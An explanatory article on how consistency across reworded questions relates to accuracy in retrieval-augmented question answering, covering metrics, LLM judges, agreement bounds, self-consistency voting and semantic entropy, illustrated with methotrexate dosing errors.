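# Consistency and accuracy in retrieval-augmented question answering, and whether consistency alone can be trusted where errors are dangerous

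## What consistency and accuracy mean in retrieval-augmented question answering

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and a language model uses the results to write an answer to a question. Developers use it for medical, legal and financial questions, among others, because the documents can be newer and more specialised than the model's training text, and because readers can check them.

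A retrieval-augmented question answering system is consistent if its answer stays the same in substance when someone rewords the question, and accurate if its answer is correct. A system that answered every simple question correctly would also be consistent on those questions, but a consistent system can give the same wrong answer to every wording. Where a wrong answer does harm, how far people can trust consistency alone depends on how often that happens and whether anyone would notice.

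### From question to answer

Before any question arrives, the developers split their documents into passages, and a small model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A question goes through the same conversion. The system's *retriever* then selects the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The *generator*, a language model, receives the question and those passages in its prompt and writes the answer. Some retrievers match keywords instead, but the order of the steps is the same.

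Rewording a question can affect both retrieval and generation. The retriever converts the reworded question into slightly different numbers, so it may pick other passages, or the same ones in another order. The generator receives the question as well as the passages, so it may answer differently even when the passages are identical. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland measured these effects separately. Their retriever picked five Wikipedia passages for each question, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers with random variation switched off. On trivia questions, 77.8% of pairs of answers agreed when the retriever picked passages separately for each wording, and 88.5% agreed when the passages were the same for every wording. Holding the passages fixed removed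 roughly half of the disagreement, and the rest came from the generator's sensitivity to phrasing.

Older work supports this view. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) described an ideal retriever as one whose choice of passages depends only on the fact in question, not on how someone phrases it. Atlas, the early RAG system tested in the paper, was more consistent than models without retrieval but still gave different answers to equivalent questions.

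### Several things go by the name of consistency

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some of the definitions in use contradict each other. For example, in research on summarisation, "factual consistency" means that a summary does not contradict its source document, whereas Hagström and colleagues use the term for answers that stay the same when the question is reworded.

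A *paraphrase set* is several wordings of one question that call for the same answer. Such sets can be hard to write because rewording a question can change its meaning. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, a language model reworded a question about a person's nationality as one about the person's ethnic background, which may have a different answer. The researchers fixed this by giving the model the correct answer along with the request for paraphrases.

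*Information consistency* is the degree to which answers to paraphrases of the same question convey the same core content, whether or not that content is true. For example, "once a week" and "every seven days" are consistent. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct, as judged against a reference answer or by an expert. It depends on which wordings are tested. Hagström and colleagues found that Atlas answered about 80% of questions correctly when each was asked in one standard wording, but it answered every wording correctly for only 42% of the facts tested.

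Another way to test consistency is to send a system the same question several times in the same words. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the answers can differ. Agreement among them is called *sampling consistency*. A system could have high sampling consistency and still give inconsistent answers to paraphrases, if it always gave one answer to the first wording and a different answer to the second.

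Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, measured sampling consistency on antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. In the summer of 2025, six investigators each put three cases to one free chatbot three times, opening a new browser session each time. The recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and by 469% for ChatGPT. OpenEvidence also came closest to the medical literature, with a 94% match. Among the other five chatbots, the more consistent ones were not always more accurate. Claude repeated itself least of the six and scored a 69% match, level with Copilot and Perplexity, while Gemini repeated itself a little more often and scored 28%. Three cases are too few to rank the chatbots. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of reference, and Claude's score fell from 69% to 28% when its answers were compared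 with Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals use. The consistency scores needed no reference, which is a large part of their appeal.

*Logical consistency* means that answers to different but related questions don't contradict each other. A system that answers "yes" to both "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" and "Is this drug dangerous in pregnancy?" contradicts itself, although neither question is a rewording of the other. *Faithfulness* is how well an answer matches the retrieved documents. A faithful answer from an irrelevant document is still wrong, and a model can ignore a bad document and answer correctly from what it learned in training.

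### One dosage question, four outcomes

Methotrexate treats both cancer and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, but on different schedules. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Methotrexate Article 31 referral public assessment report*, cancer patients may take it daily, whereas patients with autoimmune disease take a single low dose once a week. Confusing the schedules can kill patients. *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* cites a 2004 study that counted 25 deaths and 48 serious outcomes over four years, many of them from daily dosing. The British regulator, the MHRA, knew of 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020, according to its *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020). People made these errors when prescribing, dispensing or taking the drug, but a RAG system could make the same mistake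 if it answered a question about arthritis from an oncology document, which covers the right drug but the wrong disease.

Suppose a patient asks in three ways:

- How often do I take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis?
- What is the methotrexate schedule for someone with rheumatoid arthritis?
- I have rheumatoid arthritis and my doctor prescribed methotrexate. When do I take it?

The correct answer is once a week. The answers in this table are invented, but they cover the possible outcomes.

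| Outcome | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | weekly | weekly | weekly |
| Consistent and wrong | daily | daily | daily |
| Inconsistent and partly right | weekly | daily | weekly |
| Inconsistent and all wrong | daily | twice a week | every other day |

A system can answer "daily" all three times without any unusual failure. If the retriever picks the same oncology passage for every wording of the question and the generator follows it, retrieval is stable and each answer matches its source, but all three answers give the patient a dangerous instruction.

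An observer without the answer key can see whether answers agree, but three answers of "weekly" look as consistent to her as three of "daily". If she sees weekly, daily, weekly, she knows at least one answer is wrong, because the question has only one right answer. She cannot tell whether two are right, or one, or none. If all three answers differ, she knows that at most one is right, but all three may still be wrong.

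Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, formalizes this asymmetry for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. If two experts disagree on a test, they cannot both have perfect scores. If they agree completely, they could both be entirely right, entirely wrong, or anything in between. Disagreement can therefore be used to detect errors without an answer key. In his worked example, two graders (GPT-4 and a group of human experts) compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and marked each pair as a win for one side, a win for the other, or a tie. From the tallies alone, he could show that at least one grader scored no better than about 46% on at least one of those categories, whatever the correct marks were. The tallies limited how accurate the graders could have been, but he could not use them to show that either grader was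 accurate.

### Short answers and long ones

The observer's inference assumes that the question has one right answer, as short factual questions usually do. In that case, accuracy across wordings implies consistency, but not the reverse. If every wording gets the correct answer, the answers must agree, so disagreement means that at least one is wrong.

Long answers can be accurate without being consistent. For example, if the question is what a patient should know before starting methotrexate, one good answer explains the weekly schedule and why the patient should choose a set day for it. Another describes the signs of an overdose and when to get help. Both are correct, but they hardly overlap. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* used an *LLM judge* (a language model that decides whether two answers agree, or whether an answer is correct) and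 instructed it to mark long answers as inconsistent if they provided different information. Under those instructions, it should mark these two answers as inconsistent. A system could pass the same test by giving everybody the same vague paragraph.

Some short answers, like long ones, can differ without either being wrong. Hambrick and colleagues point out that experts often recommend a range of doses rather than a single figure. For one of their cases, a two-year-old on continuous dialysis, the literature supported 80 to 120 milligrams of the antibiotic meropenem per kilogram per day as a continuous infusion. Answers of 80 and 120 are both defensible, even though the second is 50% higher. Because such disagreement doesn't prove an error, interpreting a consistency score requires knowing how many right answers the question allows.

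### Steady instruments and true ones

The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) draws a similar distinction for measurements. It defines *precision* as the closeness of test results to each other under stated conditions, and *trueness* as the closeness of their long-run average to the true value. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms heavy every morning is precise but not true. Its constant error is called *bias*, and detecting it requires putting a known weight on the scale, because repeat weighings will all contain the same error.

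The standard also distinguishes kinds of precision by what may vary between measurements. Every influence on the result stays constant under repeatability conditions, while some or all of them change under reproducibility conditions, so the results scatter more. Sending a RAG system the same question twice in the same words resembles a repeatability test. Rewording the question and letting the retriever search again is closer to a reproducibility test.

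The analogy has limits. ISO uses "accuracy" for trueness and precision together, while in question answering the word means only the share of correct answers. The standard applies only to results on a continuous scale. Weighings that scatter evenly around the true value have an average close to it, but "weekly" and "daily" cannot be averaged, and the closest substitute is a vote. Metrologists do sometimes use agreement in place of truth. Trueness is measured against a reference value, and when no theoretical, certified or consensus value is available, the standard allows the mean of a specified population of measurements to be used instead.

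### Where errors are dangerous

A use of a RAG system is *safety-critical* when somebody may act on a wrong answer and suffer serious harm that is hard to undo. Medicine is the clearest example, but law and finance also qualify, although the harm there may be a lost case or lost savings rather than an injury. Novikova and colleagues list all three as settings where conflicting or incorrect information causes particular trouble. The same system can have both safety-critical and other uses. If a hospital used one system to answer questions about dosing and visiting hours, only the dosing questions would be safety-critical.

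There are three positions on what consistency is worth in such settings. One is that agreement among answers is evidence of correctness, because a system that has the right answer available will tend to give it however the question is worded, while guesses will vary. Another is that consistency is a requirement in its own right, because two customers who ask a bank how to close a savings account should get the same instructions. The third is that agreement cannot guarantee that an answer is correct, because whatever causes an error under one wording may cause it under all of them.

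One can require a system to be consistent without treating consistency as proof that its answers are correct. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* calls for the same guidance in healthcare, finance and law however a question is phrased, but it also warns that a system that is wrong every time may look more authoritative than one whose answers vary.

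## How consistency is measured and what a score implies about accuracy

To measure consistency, researchers write several wordings of each question, collect the system's answers and count how often two answers to the same question agree. The result depends heavily on how they define agreement and whether the rewordings keep the question's meaning. For questions with one right answer, they can use the score to calculate the highest accuracy the system could have, but the score doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy.

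### Consistency at three points in the system

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* uses three scores to separate the retriever's effect from the generator's.

*Retriever consistency* is the overlap between the passages that different wordings retrieve. Let $R_i$ be the set of passages that the retriever picks for wording $i$. For each pair of wordings, one counts the passages that appear in both sets and divides by the number of different passages in the two sets together. The score is the average over all $N$ pairs that one can form from $n$ wordings:

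$$C_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|R_i \cap R_j|}{|R_i \cup R_j|}, \qquad N = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If two wordings retrieve five passages each and have three in common, their overlap is 3/7, or 43%. The formula ignores the order of the passages, and it treats two passages as different even if they state the same fact.

*End-to-end consistency* compares the answers. Each wording goes through the whole system, retrieves its own passages and produces an answer $y_i$. A similarity function then scores each pair of answers between 0 and 1, and the scores are averaged over all pairs:

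$$C_{\text{e2e}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

If the similarity function is an LLM judge that answers yes or no, the consistency score is the share of pairs that the judge marks as consistent.

*Generator consistency* uses the same formula, but the generator receives the same passages for every wording, the ones retrieved for the original question. Any remaining disagreement comes from the generator's sensitivity to phrasing. Hagström and colleagues had already kept the passages constant in this way in 2023. They also gave Atlas the same irrelevant passages for every wording, which lowered both consistency and accuracy, so identical passages help only if they are relevant to the question.

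The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with five paraphrases of each question and an LLM judge comparing the answers.

| Dataset | Type of question | Retriever consistency | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | short facts | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 |
| HotpotQA | short facts | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | several facts combined | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 |
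| MuSiQue | several facts combined | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| ELI5 | long explanations | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| Natural Questions | long answers | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

Holding the passages fixed raised agreement on every dataset, with the largest gain on MuSiQue, from 48.2% to 69.7%. It removed between a quarter (HotpotQA) and about half (TriviaQA) of the original disagreement. If that reduction is taken as the retriever's part, the generator's sensitivity to phrasing accounts for the rest, which is at least half of the disagreement on every dataset.

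Across datasets, passage overlap is a poor guide to whether answers agree. TriviaQA has the second-lowest overlap but the highest agreement, probably because many Wikipedia passages contain the answer to a typical trivia question, so the retriever can pick different ones without changing the answer. Overlap matters more within a single dataset. On Natural Questions, answers agreed more often when the retriever returned similar passages for different wordings of a question.

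### When two answers count as the same

Early tests of consistency required two answers to be identical, which works if every answer is a single word. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) replaced this requirement with an *agreement function*, any method of deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. Researchers now use several agreement functions, which can give very different scores to the same answers.

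The methods that need the least computation count shared words. BLEU, developed to evaluate machine translation, measures what share of one answer's words, or short runs of words, also appear in the other, with a penalty if the first answer is shorter. "Take it once a week" and "Take it once a day" share four of their five words, so they score 80% on single words, although following the second could kill a patient with arthritis. "Once a week" and "every seven days" score zero. On ELI5, the LLM judge scored answers at 62.8% for end-to-end consistency, while BLEU scored the same answers at 8.6%.

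BLEU is better at ranking pairs of answers than these examples suggest. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were. Each prompt went to only one of three small models, which answered it ten times. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings. The best of the other three measures, which compares sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that retrievers also use to compare texts), had a correlation of 0.75. For two of the three models, though, all the measures did much worse on real chat prompts, where correlations were 0.58 to 0.70, than on simple questions about a story, where they were 0.82 to 0.91.

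A high correlation also doesn't make the scores usable as percentages. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared answers from four models with reference summaries. The average embedding similarity between answers and summaries was above 99% for every model, while BLEU on single words was below 8%. Two texts can have close embeddings because they share a subject, even if one recommends a daily dose and the other a weekly one.

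*Entailment tests* are stricter. They use a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and count two answers as the same if each follows from the other. "Weekly" and "every seven days" should pass, but "weekly" and "weekly, on Mondays" should fail because the first answer doesn't specify a day. In the comparison with reference summaries, only 3.4% to 9.0% of answers passed an entailment test, although their embeddings were nearly identical to the references'.

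Entailment tests work fairly well on short answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that one such model grouped them correctly 94% of the time. Most of its mistakes came from separating refusals that had the same meaning but different wording. *Anchor and Check* (2026) found the opposite mistake in 8% of 200 merged pairs, where the answers clearly differed in meaning. Switching from exact matching to entailment also made that paper's agreement-based methods slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

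LLM judges can take more context into account than entailment models. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), an entailment model scored a company's promise not to share video data as almost certainly contradicting its sharing of usernames and email addresses. Three LLM judges found no contradiction, because these are different kinds of data. But the judges weren't equally strict. On one collection of privacy policies, Google's model labelled 6.5% of pairs contradictory, Anthropic's 13.0% and OpenAI's 16.4%.

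Such differences make it risky to compare scores from different judges. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-4o judged those of Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model. On ELI5 the two systems scored 62.8% and 35.3%, and some of that gap may come from the judges. The judge's instructions also affect the score. For short answers, the judge received only the two answers, without the question, and had to decide whether they were consistent "with each other". Nothing in that input showed whether "Paris" and "France" were answers to a question about a city, in which case "France" would be wrong or incomplete.

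The evidence is better on how well LLM judges assess correctness. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic verdicts on 1,288 answers with human ones. Exact matching with the reference answer correlated at only 0.22 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.75 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.85 for the best judge. Even the best judge's correlation was only 0.35 on questions about people's jobs, where answers often listed more or fewer occupations than the reference. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 92.8% of items in lists of facts. The judges in both studies could compare an answer with a reference, and their results don't guarantee success at the related task of deciding whether two answers agree with each other.

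If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct for them. Let $q_1$ be the share of truly agreeing pairs that the judge recognises, and $q_0$ the share of truly disagreeing pairs that it recognises. If the true consistency is $C$, the judge will report

$$C_{\text{obs}} = C q_1 + (1 - C)(1 - q_0)$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this formula for judgments of correctness, but the arithmetic is the same for agreement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves it for the true value:

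$$C = \frac{C_{\text{obs}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For example, if a judge is right about 90% of the pairs that agree and 90% of the pairs that don't, a perfectly consistent system will score only 90%, and a system whose answers never agree will score 10%. Estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ requires people to label a sample of pairs.

### Bad paraphrases look like inconsistency

A consistency test also gives misleading results if the paraphrases don't ask for the same answer. In one case, a question about nationality turned into one about ethnic background. "American" and "Irish" may then both be right, but the judge will count them as inconsistent and lower the system's score because of a faulty paraphrase.

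*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measured how much damage this can do. Llama-3.1-70B wrote one set of paraphrases with the reference (gold) answer in its prompt and another without it. The prompt with the gold answer required every paraphrase to have exactly that answer. The system's answers exactly matched the gold answer on 37.0% of the original HotpotQA questions, 36.4% of the paraphrases written with the gold answer, and 27.4% of those written without it. The system was the same throughout, so the nine-point gap between the two sets of paraphrases came from the questions.

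The result weakens one advantage of consistency scores, that they need no answer key. The researchers needed one to write reliable paraphrases of short questions, even though comparing the answers doesn't require it. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, they wrote paraphrases without an answer key and reported no such problem, and accuracy fell by only two or three points from the original questions to the paraphrases.

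Someone without an answer key can check the paraphrases in other ways. *The Wording Effect* (2026) had a model check, for each rewording, whether a reader who had never seen the original would arrive at the same answer. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 paraphrases that a model wrote without gold answers, and found that 13 had changed a number and six stopped mid-sentence. The error rate was low, but comparing numbers would not catch a change from nationality to ethnic background. *SPARTA* (2025) found that language models used as checkers also made mistakes, often accepting paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

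### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose each question has exactly one right answer, every paraphrase asks for that answer, and the judge makes no mistakes. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy over all the wordings, and $C$ the share of answer pairs that agree.

A pair chosen at random contains $2(1-a)$ wrong answers on average, and the chance that it disagrees is $1-C$. Since every disagreeing pair contains at least one wrong answer, $2(1-a)$ must be at least $1-C$, which gives a ceiling on accuracy:

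$$a \le \frac{1+C}{2}$$

If a system answers the methotrexate question three times with "weekly", "daily" and "weekly", one pair of answers in three agrees, so at most two-thirds of the answers are right. This upper limit on accuracy is most useful for ruling systems out. If a hospital requires 95% accuracy and a system's answers agree in only 85% of pairs, its accuracy is at most 92.5%, and the hospital can reject it without knowing any of the right answers.

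If two answers agree, they are either both right or both wrong. The share of pairs in which both are right can't be larger than $a$, because each of those pairs has a right answer in first place, and a randomly chosen answer is right with probability $a$. Any agreement beyond that must be agreement on a wrong answer:

$$\text{share of pairs agreeing on a wrong answer} \ge C - a$$

This inequality requires an accuracy figure, so somebody has to check at least a sample of answers. It then gives a minimum for errors that are consistent across paraphrases, which comparing answers cannot reveal.

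Accuracy also forces a certain amount of agreement. If a system answers $na$ of a question's $n$ wordings correctly, those answers all agree with one another. They form $na(na-1)/2$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so

$$C \ge \frac{na^2 - a}{n-1}$$

For example, if four out of five answers are right, at least six of the ten pairs agree. The wrong answer can disagree with the other four, so a consistency score can be well below accuracy. The inequality also holds for averages over many questions because the right-hand side is a convex function of $a$. Variation in accuracy between questions can therefore only raise the average minimum agreement. When few answers agree, this formula limits accuracy more tightly than the ceiling above. If three wordings get three different answers, $C$ is zero and the ceiling allows half of the answers to be right, but this formula allows only one in three.

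Full agreement ($C = 1$) across a set of questions is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 1, so high agreement under any of these formulas does not guarantee a minimum accuracy. When answers to a question disagree, at least one is wrong. If it is a yes-or-no question, one answer in each disagreeing pair must also be right.

The ceiling can also be far above the true figure. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example of two graders, the ceiling on the worst score was about 46%, but the actual score was about 14%.

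### Most of the agreement on MuSiQue was on wrong answers

The next table applies the formulas to the untrained Llama-3.1-8B system. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* reports the consistency and accuracy figures. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and do not appear in the paper. Accuracy here is *relaxed match*, which counts an answer as right if it contains the gold answer. All figures are percentages.

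| Dataset | End-to-end consistency | Accuracy | Ceiling on accuracy | Minimum share of pairs agreeing on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 | 74.0 | 88.9 | 3.8 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 42.0 | 81.3 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 | 37.0 | 82.8 | 28.5 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 | 12.0 | 74.1 | 36.2 |

On MuSiQue, 48.2% of pairs agreed but only 12.0% of answers were right, so at least 36.2% of all pairs, or three-quarters of those that agreed, agreed on a wrong answer. Trusting an answer because a second wording produced the same one would usually have been a mistake. On TriviaQA the minimum is only 3.8%, so agreement could be a good sign there, although the formula doesn't rule out a larger share of consistent errors.

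The consistency scores alone do not show how much accuracy varied across the datasets. The ceilings range from 74% to 89%, while the accuracies range from 12% to 74%. The scores also fail to rank the datasets by accuracy, since the system was more consistent on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA but less accurate.

The MuSiQue figure depends on several measurements that could be inaccurate. The 12.0% accuracy is for the original questions, whereas the consistency score compares answers across paraphrases of those questions. Using the accuracy on the paraphrases, 11.0%, raises the minimum slightly, to 37.2%.

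Relaxed match can miss a right answer that is worded differently, such as "USA" for "United States". If that happened often, true accuracy was higher than measured and fewer pairs agreed on a wrong answer. Ho and colleagues found large undercounts with exact match, which is stricter. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.3% by exact match and 70.7% when an LLM judge reviewed the answers that had failed to match. However, the minimum on MuSiQue would disappear only if true accuracy were at least 48.2%, about four times the measured figure. Relaxed match can also overcount right answers by accepting one that mentions the right name among several wrong ones.

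The judge may have counted too many answers as agreeing. By the correction formula, even if it marked every real agreement correctly, it would have to mark about 41% of real disagreements as consistent before the minimum fell to zero. That is a high error rate, but the paper doesn't report how often this judge's verdicts on pairs of answers match people's, so a smaller reduction in the minimum is quite possible.

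Some of the agreeing pairs may also be refusals. If the system responded to both wordings of a question by saying that the passages didn't contain the answer, the judge would probably count the replies as consistent, and relaxed match would count both as wrong. In a hospital, two refusals are much less dangerous than two identical wrong doses, but these figures don't distinguish between them.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and MuSiQue is hard for it. A stronger system will make fewer errors, so a smaller share of its answers will be consistent but wrong. But most of the errors it does make can still be consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions and found that 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8 out of 1.

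### Why the bounds fail for long answers

The ceiling on accuracy assumes that two different answers can't both be correct, which is untrue of many long answers. If every wording of a question about methotrexate got a different but correct explanation, accuracy would be 100% and consistency zero, but the ceiling formula would put accuracy at 50% or less. The formula for forced agreement also fails, because correct answers to an open question need not agree.

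On ELI5, the system's end-to-end consistency was 62.8%, and an LLM judge marked 74.0% of its answers as correct. The formula's ceiling of 81.4% is not a valid limit on accuracy, even though the measured accuracy falls below it. Accuracy could have been 95% with the same consistency score.

A weaker form of the inequality for consistent errors still holds. At least $C - a$ of all pairs agree while containing at least one wrong answer. The two answers need not have the same error, or even both be wrong, because a judge may decide that two long answers present the same core information even though one of them gets the dose wrong. On ELI5, $C - a$ is negative, so it gives no useful lower bound.

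The bounds can still be useful for a single fact inside a long answer. A hospital could extract the methotrexate dosing frequency from each answer and compare only those frequencies. Since only one frequency is right, any disagreement means that at least one patient would get the wrong instructions.

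## The case for treating agreement as evidence of correctness

People who use agreement to check answers reason that there are many ways to get a factual question wrong and usually only one way to get it right, so an answer that recurs is more likely to be true. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, compare this to everyday experience, where someone who gets the same result by several different methods has more reason to trust it.

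### When a matching answer is worth something

The argument holds only if errors are spread over many wrong answers and are largely independent, so that making an error once doesn't make it likely to recur.

Suppose a system gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random from $k$ wrong answers. If two independent answers agree, the probability that they are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2/k}$$

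With $p = 0.3$ and ten possible wrong answers, this comes to 65%, so a second matching answer more than doubles the probability of being right. With only one possible wrong answer, as in a yes-or-no question, it comes to 16%, and agreement is evidence against the answer. In this model, agreement helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about voting, where the right answer can win even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

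Independence matters just as much. Suppose that half the time the second answer repeats the first, right or wrong, because the same document produced both. With ten possible wrong answers, the probability that two matching answers are right falls from 65% to 34%, barely above the 30% for a single answer. If the second answer always repeats the first, agreement is no evidence of correctness.

Repeated samples from a language model are independent only in the narrow sense that each is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. If the model has learned a falsehood, those probabilities favour it. Taking more samples then gives a better estimate of the model's most likely answer but does not show whether that answer is true. In a RAG system, the samples usually share the same retrieved documents too. The Llama-3.1-8B system's results on MuSiQue are hard to reconcile with the two conditions, since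 at least three-quarters of its agreeing pairs agreed on a wrong answer.

### Voting over many solutions

Researchers built several methods on this argument between 2022 and 2024. Newer models have long overtaken the ones they tested, but later methods for RAG borrow heavily from these earlier methods.

In a method they called *self-consistency*, Wang and colleagues at Google gave a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, and took the most common final answer. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When PaLM-540B, a large Google model, wrote a single solution with random variation switched off, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two of the sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25,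 by different routes: one subtracted both distances from 60, and the other first placed the second stop at mile 45. Two faulty routes would be less likely to lead to the same answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Its exact-match score on HotpotQA, where it answered factual questions from memory, rose less, from 28.9% to 33.8%. This may be because there are fewer ways to reach a remembered fact than to work out a sum. If a model has the wrong birthplace for someone, every line of reasoning that uses the birthplace will contain the same mistake.

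Another of their experiments suggests that votes help most when they come from different reasoning. LaMDA-137B, an older Google model, solved 17.1% of the maths problems in one attempt. When they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and took a vote, accuracy rose to only 19.2%, compared with 27.7% when they sampled 40 lines of reasoning instead. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, similarly attributes the method's success to the tendency of mistaken lines of reasoning to be diverse and end in random errors.

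Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on the maths problems rose with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model's answer is unreliable. Unlike voting, which uses agreement to choose a better answer, this can lead a system to withhold one.

A vote requires short answers that software can count. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied the idea to longer text. The method samples several more passages from the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original against them, on the assumption that the model probably invented a sentence that the other passages don't support. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists ways to make this comparison, from counting shared runs of words to asking a language model, which worked best but needed a lot of computation. On 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about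 individual people, SelfCheckGPT detected false statements better than the methods it was compared with, including some that used the model's own word probabilities. A later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, has a check that needs less computation and treats words as suspicious if they and their near-synonyms are rare in the other samples.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

The best-known detector of this kind is *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it because earlier measures treated differences in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as signs of uncertainty.

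The method samples several answers, typically ten, to one wording of the question, then groups them by meaning. An entailment model compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and the answer joins a group if each answer implies the other. The model also receives the question, because an answer such as "weekly" doesn't make a claim on its own. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the grouping was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA, a set of questions about short texts.

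The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

This is the simple, "discrete" version. The original weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires access to those probabilities.

Suppose a system answers the methotrexate question ten times, with seven answers of "weekly", two of "daily" and one of "twice a week". The semantic entropy is

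$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The unit is the *nat*, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If three of the seven "weekly" answers said "every seven days" and the entailment model failed to group them with the other four, the score would rise to 1.28 nats.

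Entropy is zero whether all ten answers are "weekly" or all ten are "daily". Swapping "weekly" and "daily" in the first example makes seven answers dangerous but leaves the score at 0.80. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so any connection with truth has to come from models tending to give more varied answers when they are wrong.

Kuhn and colleagues found that a model's answers varied more when it was wrong. They sampled ten answers to each question from OPT-30B, an open model from Meta. On TriviaQA, which the model answered from memory, the samples had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model had the relevant text in front of it, the averages were lower and closer together, at 1.77 and 1.27. The text may not be the only reason the answers varied less on CoQA, because the model was also right far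 more often there (82.3% against 50.6%).

Researchers usually score these detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

### The *Nature* results and what they leave out

The method became widely known through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The paper tested it on six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school maths. Its average AUROC over the 30 combinations was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and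 0.687 for a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The method's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every family and size of model.

They also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4, splitting the text into 150 claims about 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. A claim with high average entropy was probably false. The method again beat the alternatives on AUROC, although asking GPT-4 about its own claims did slightly better once the least certain fifth of claims were set aside.

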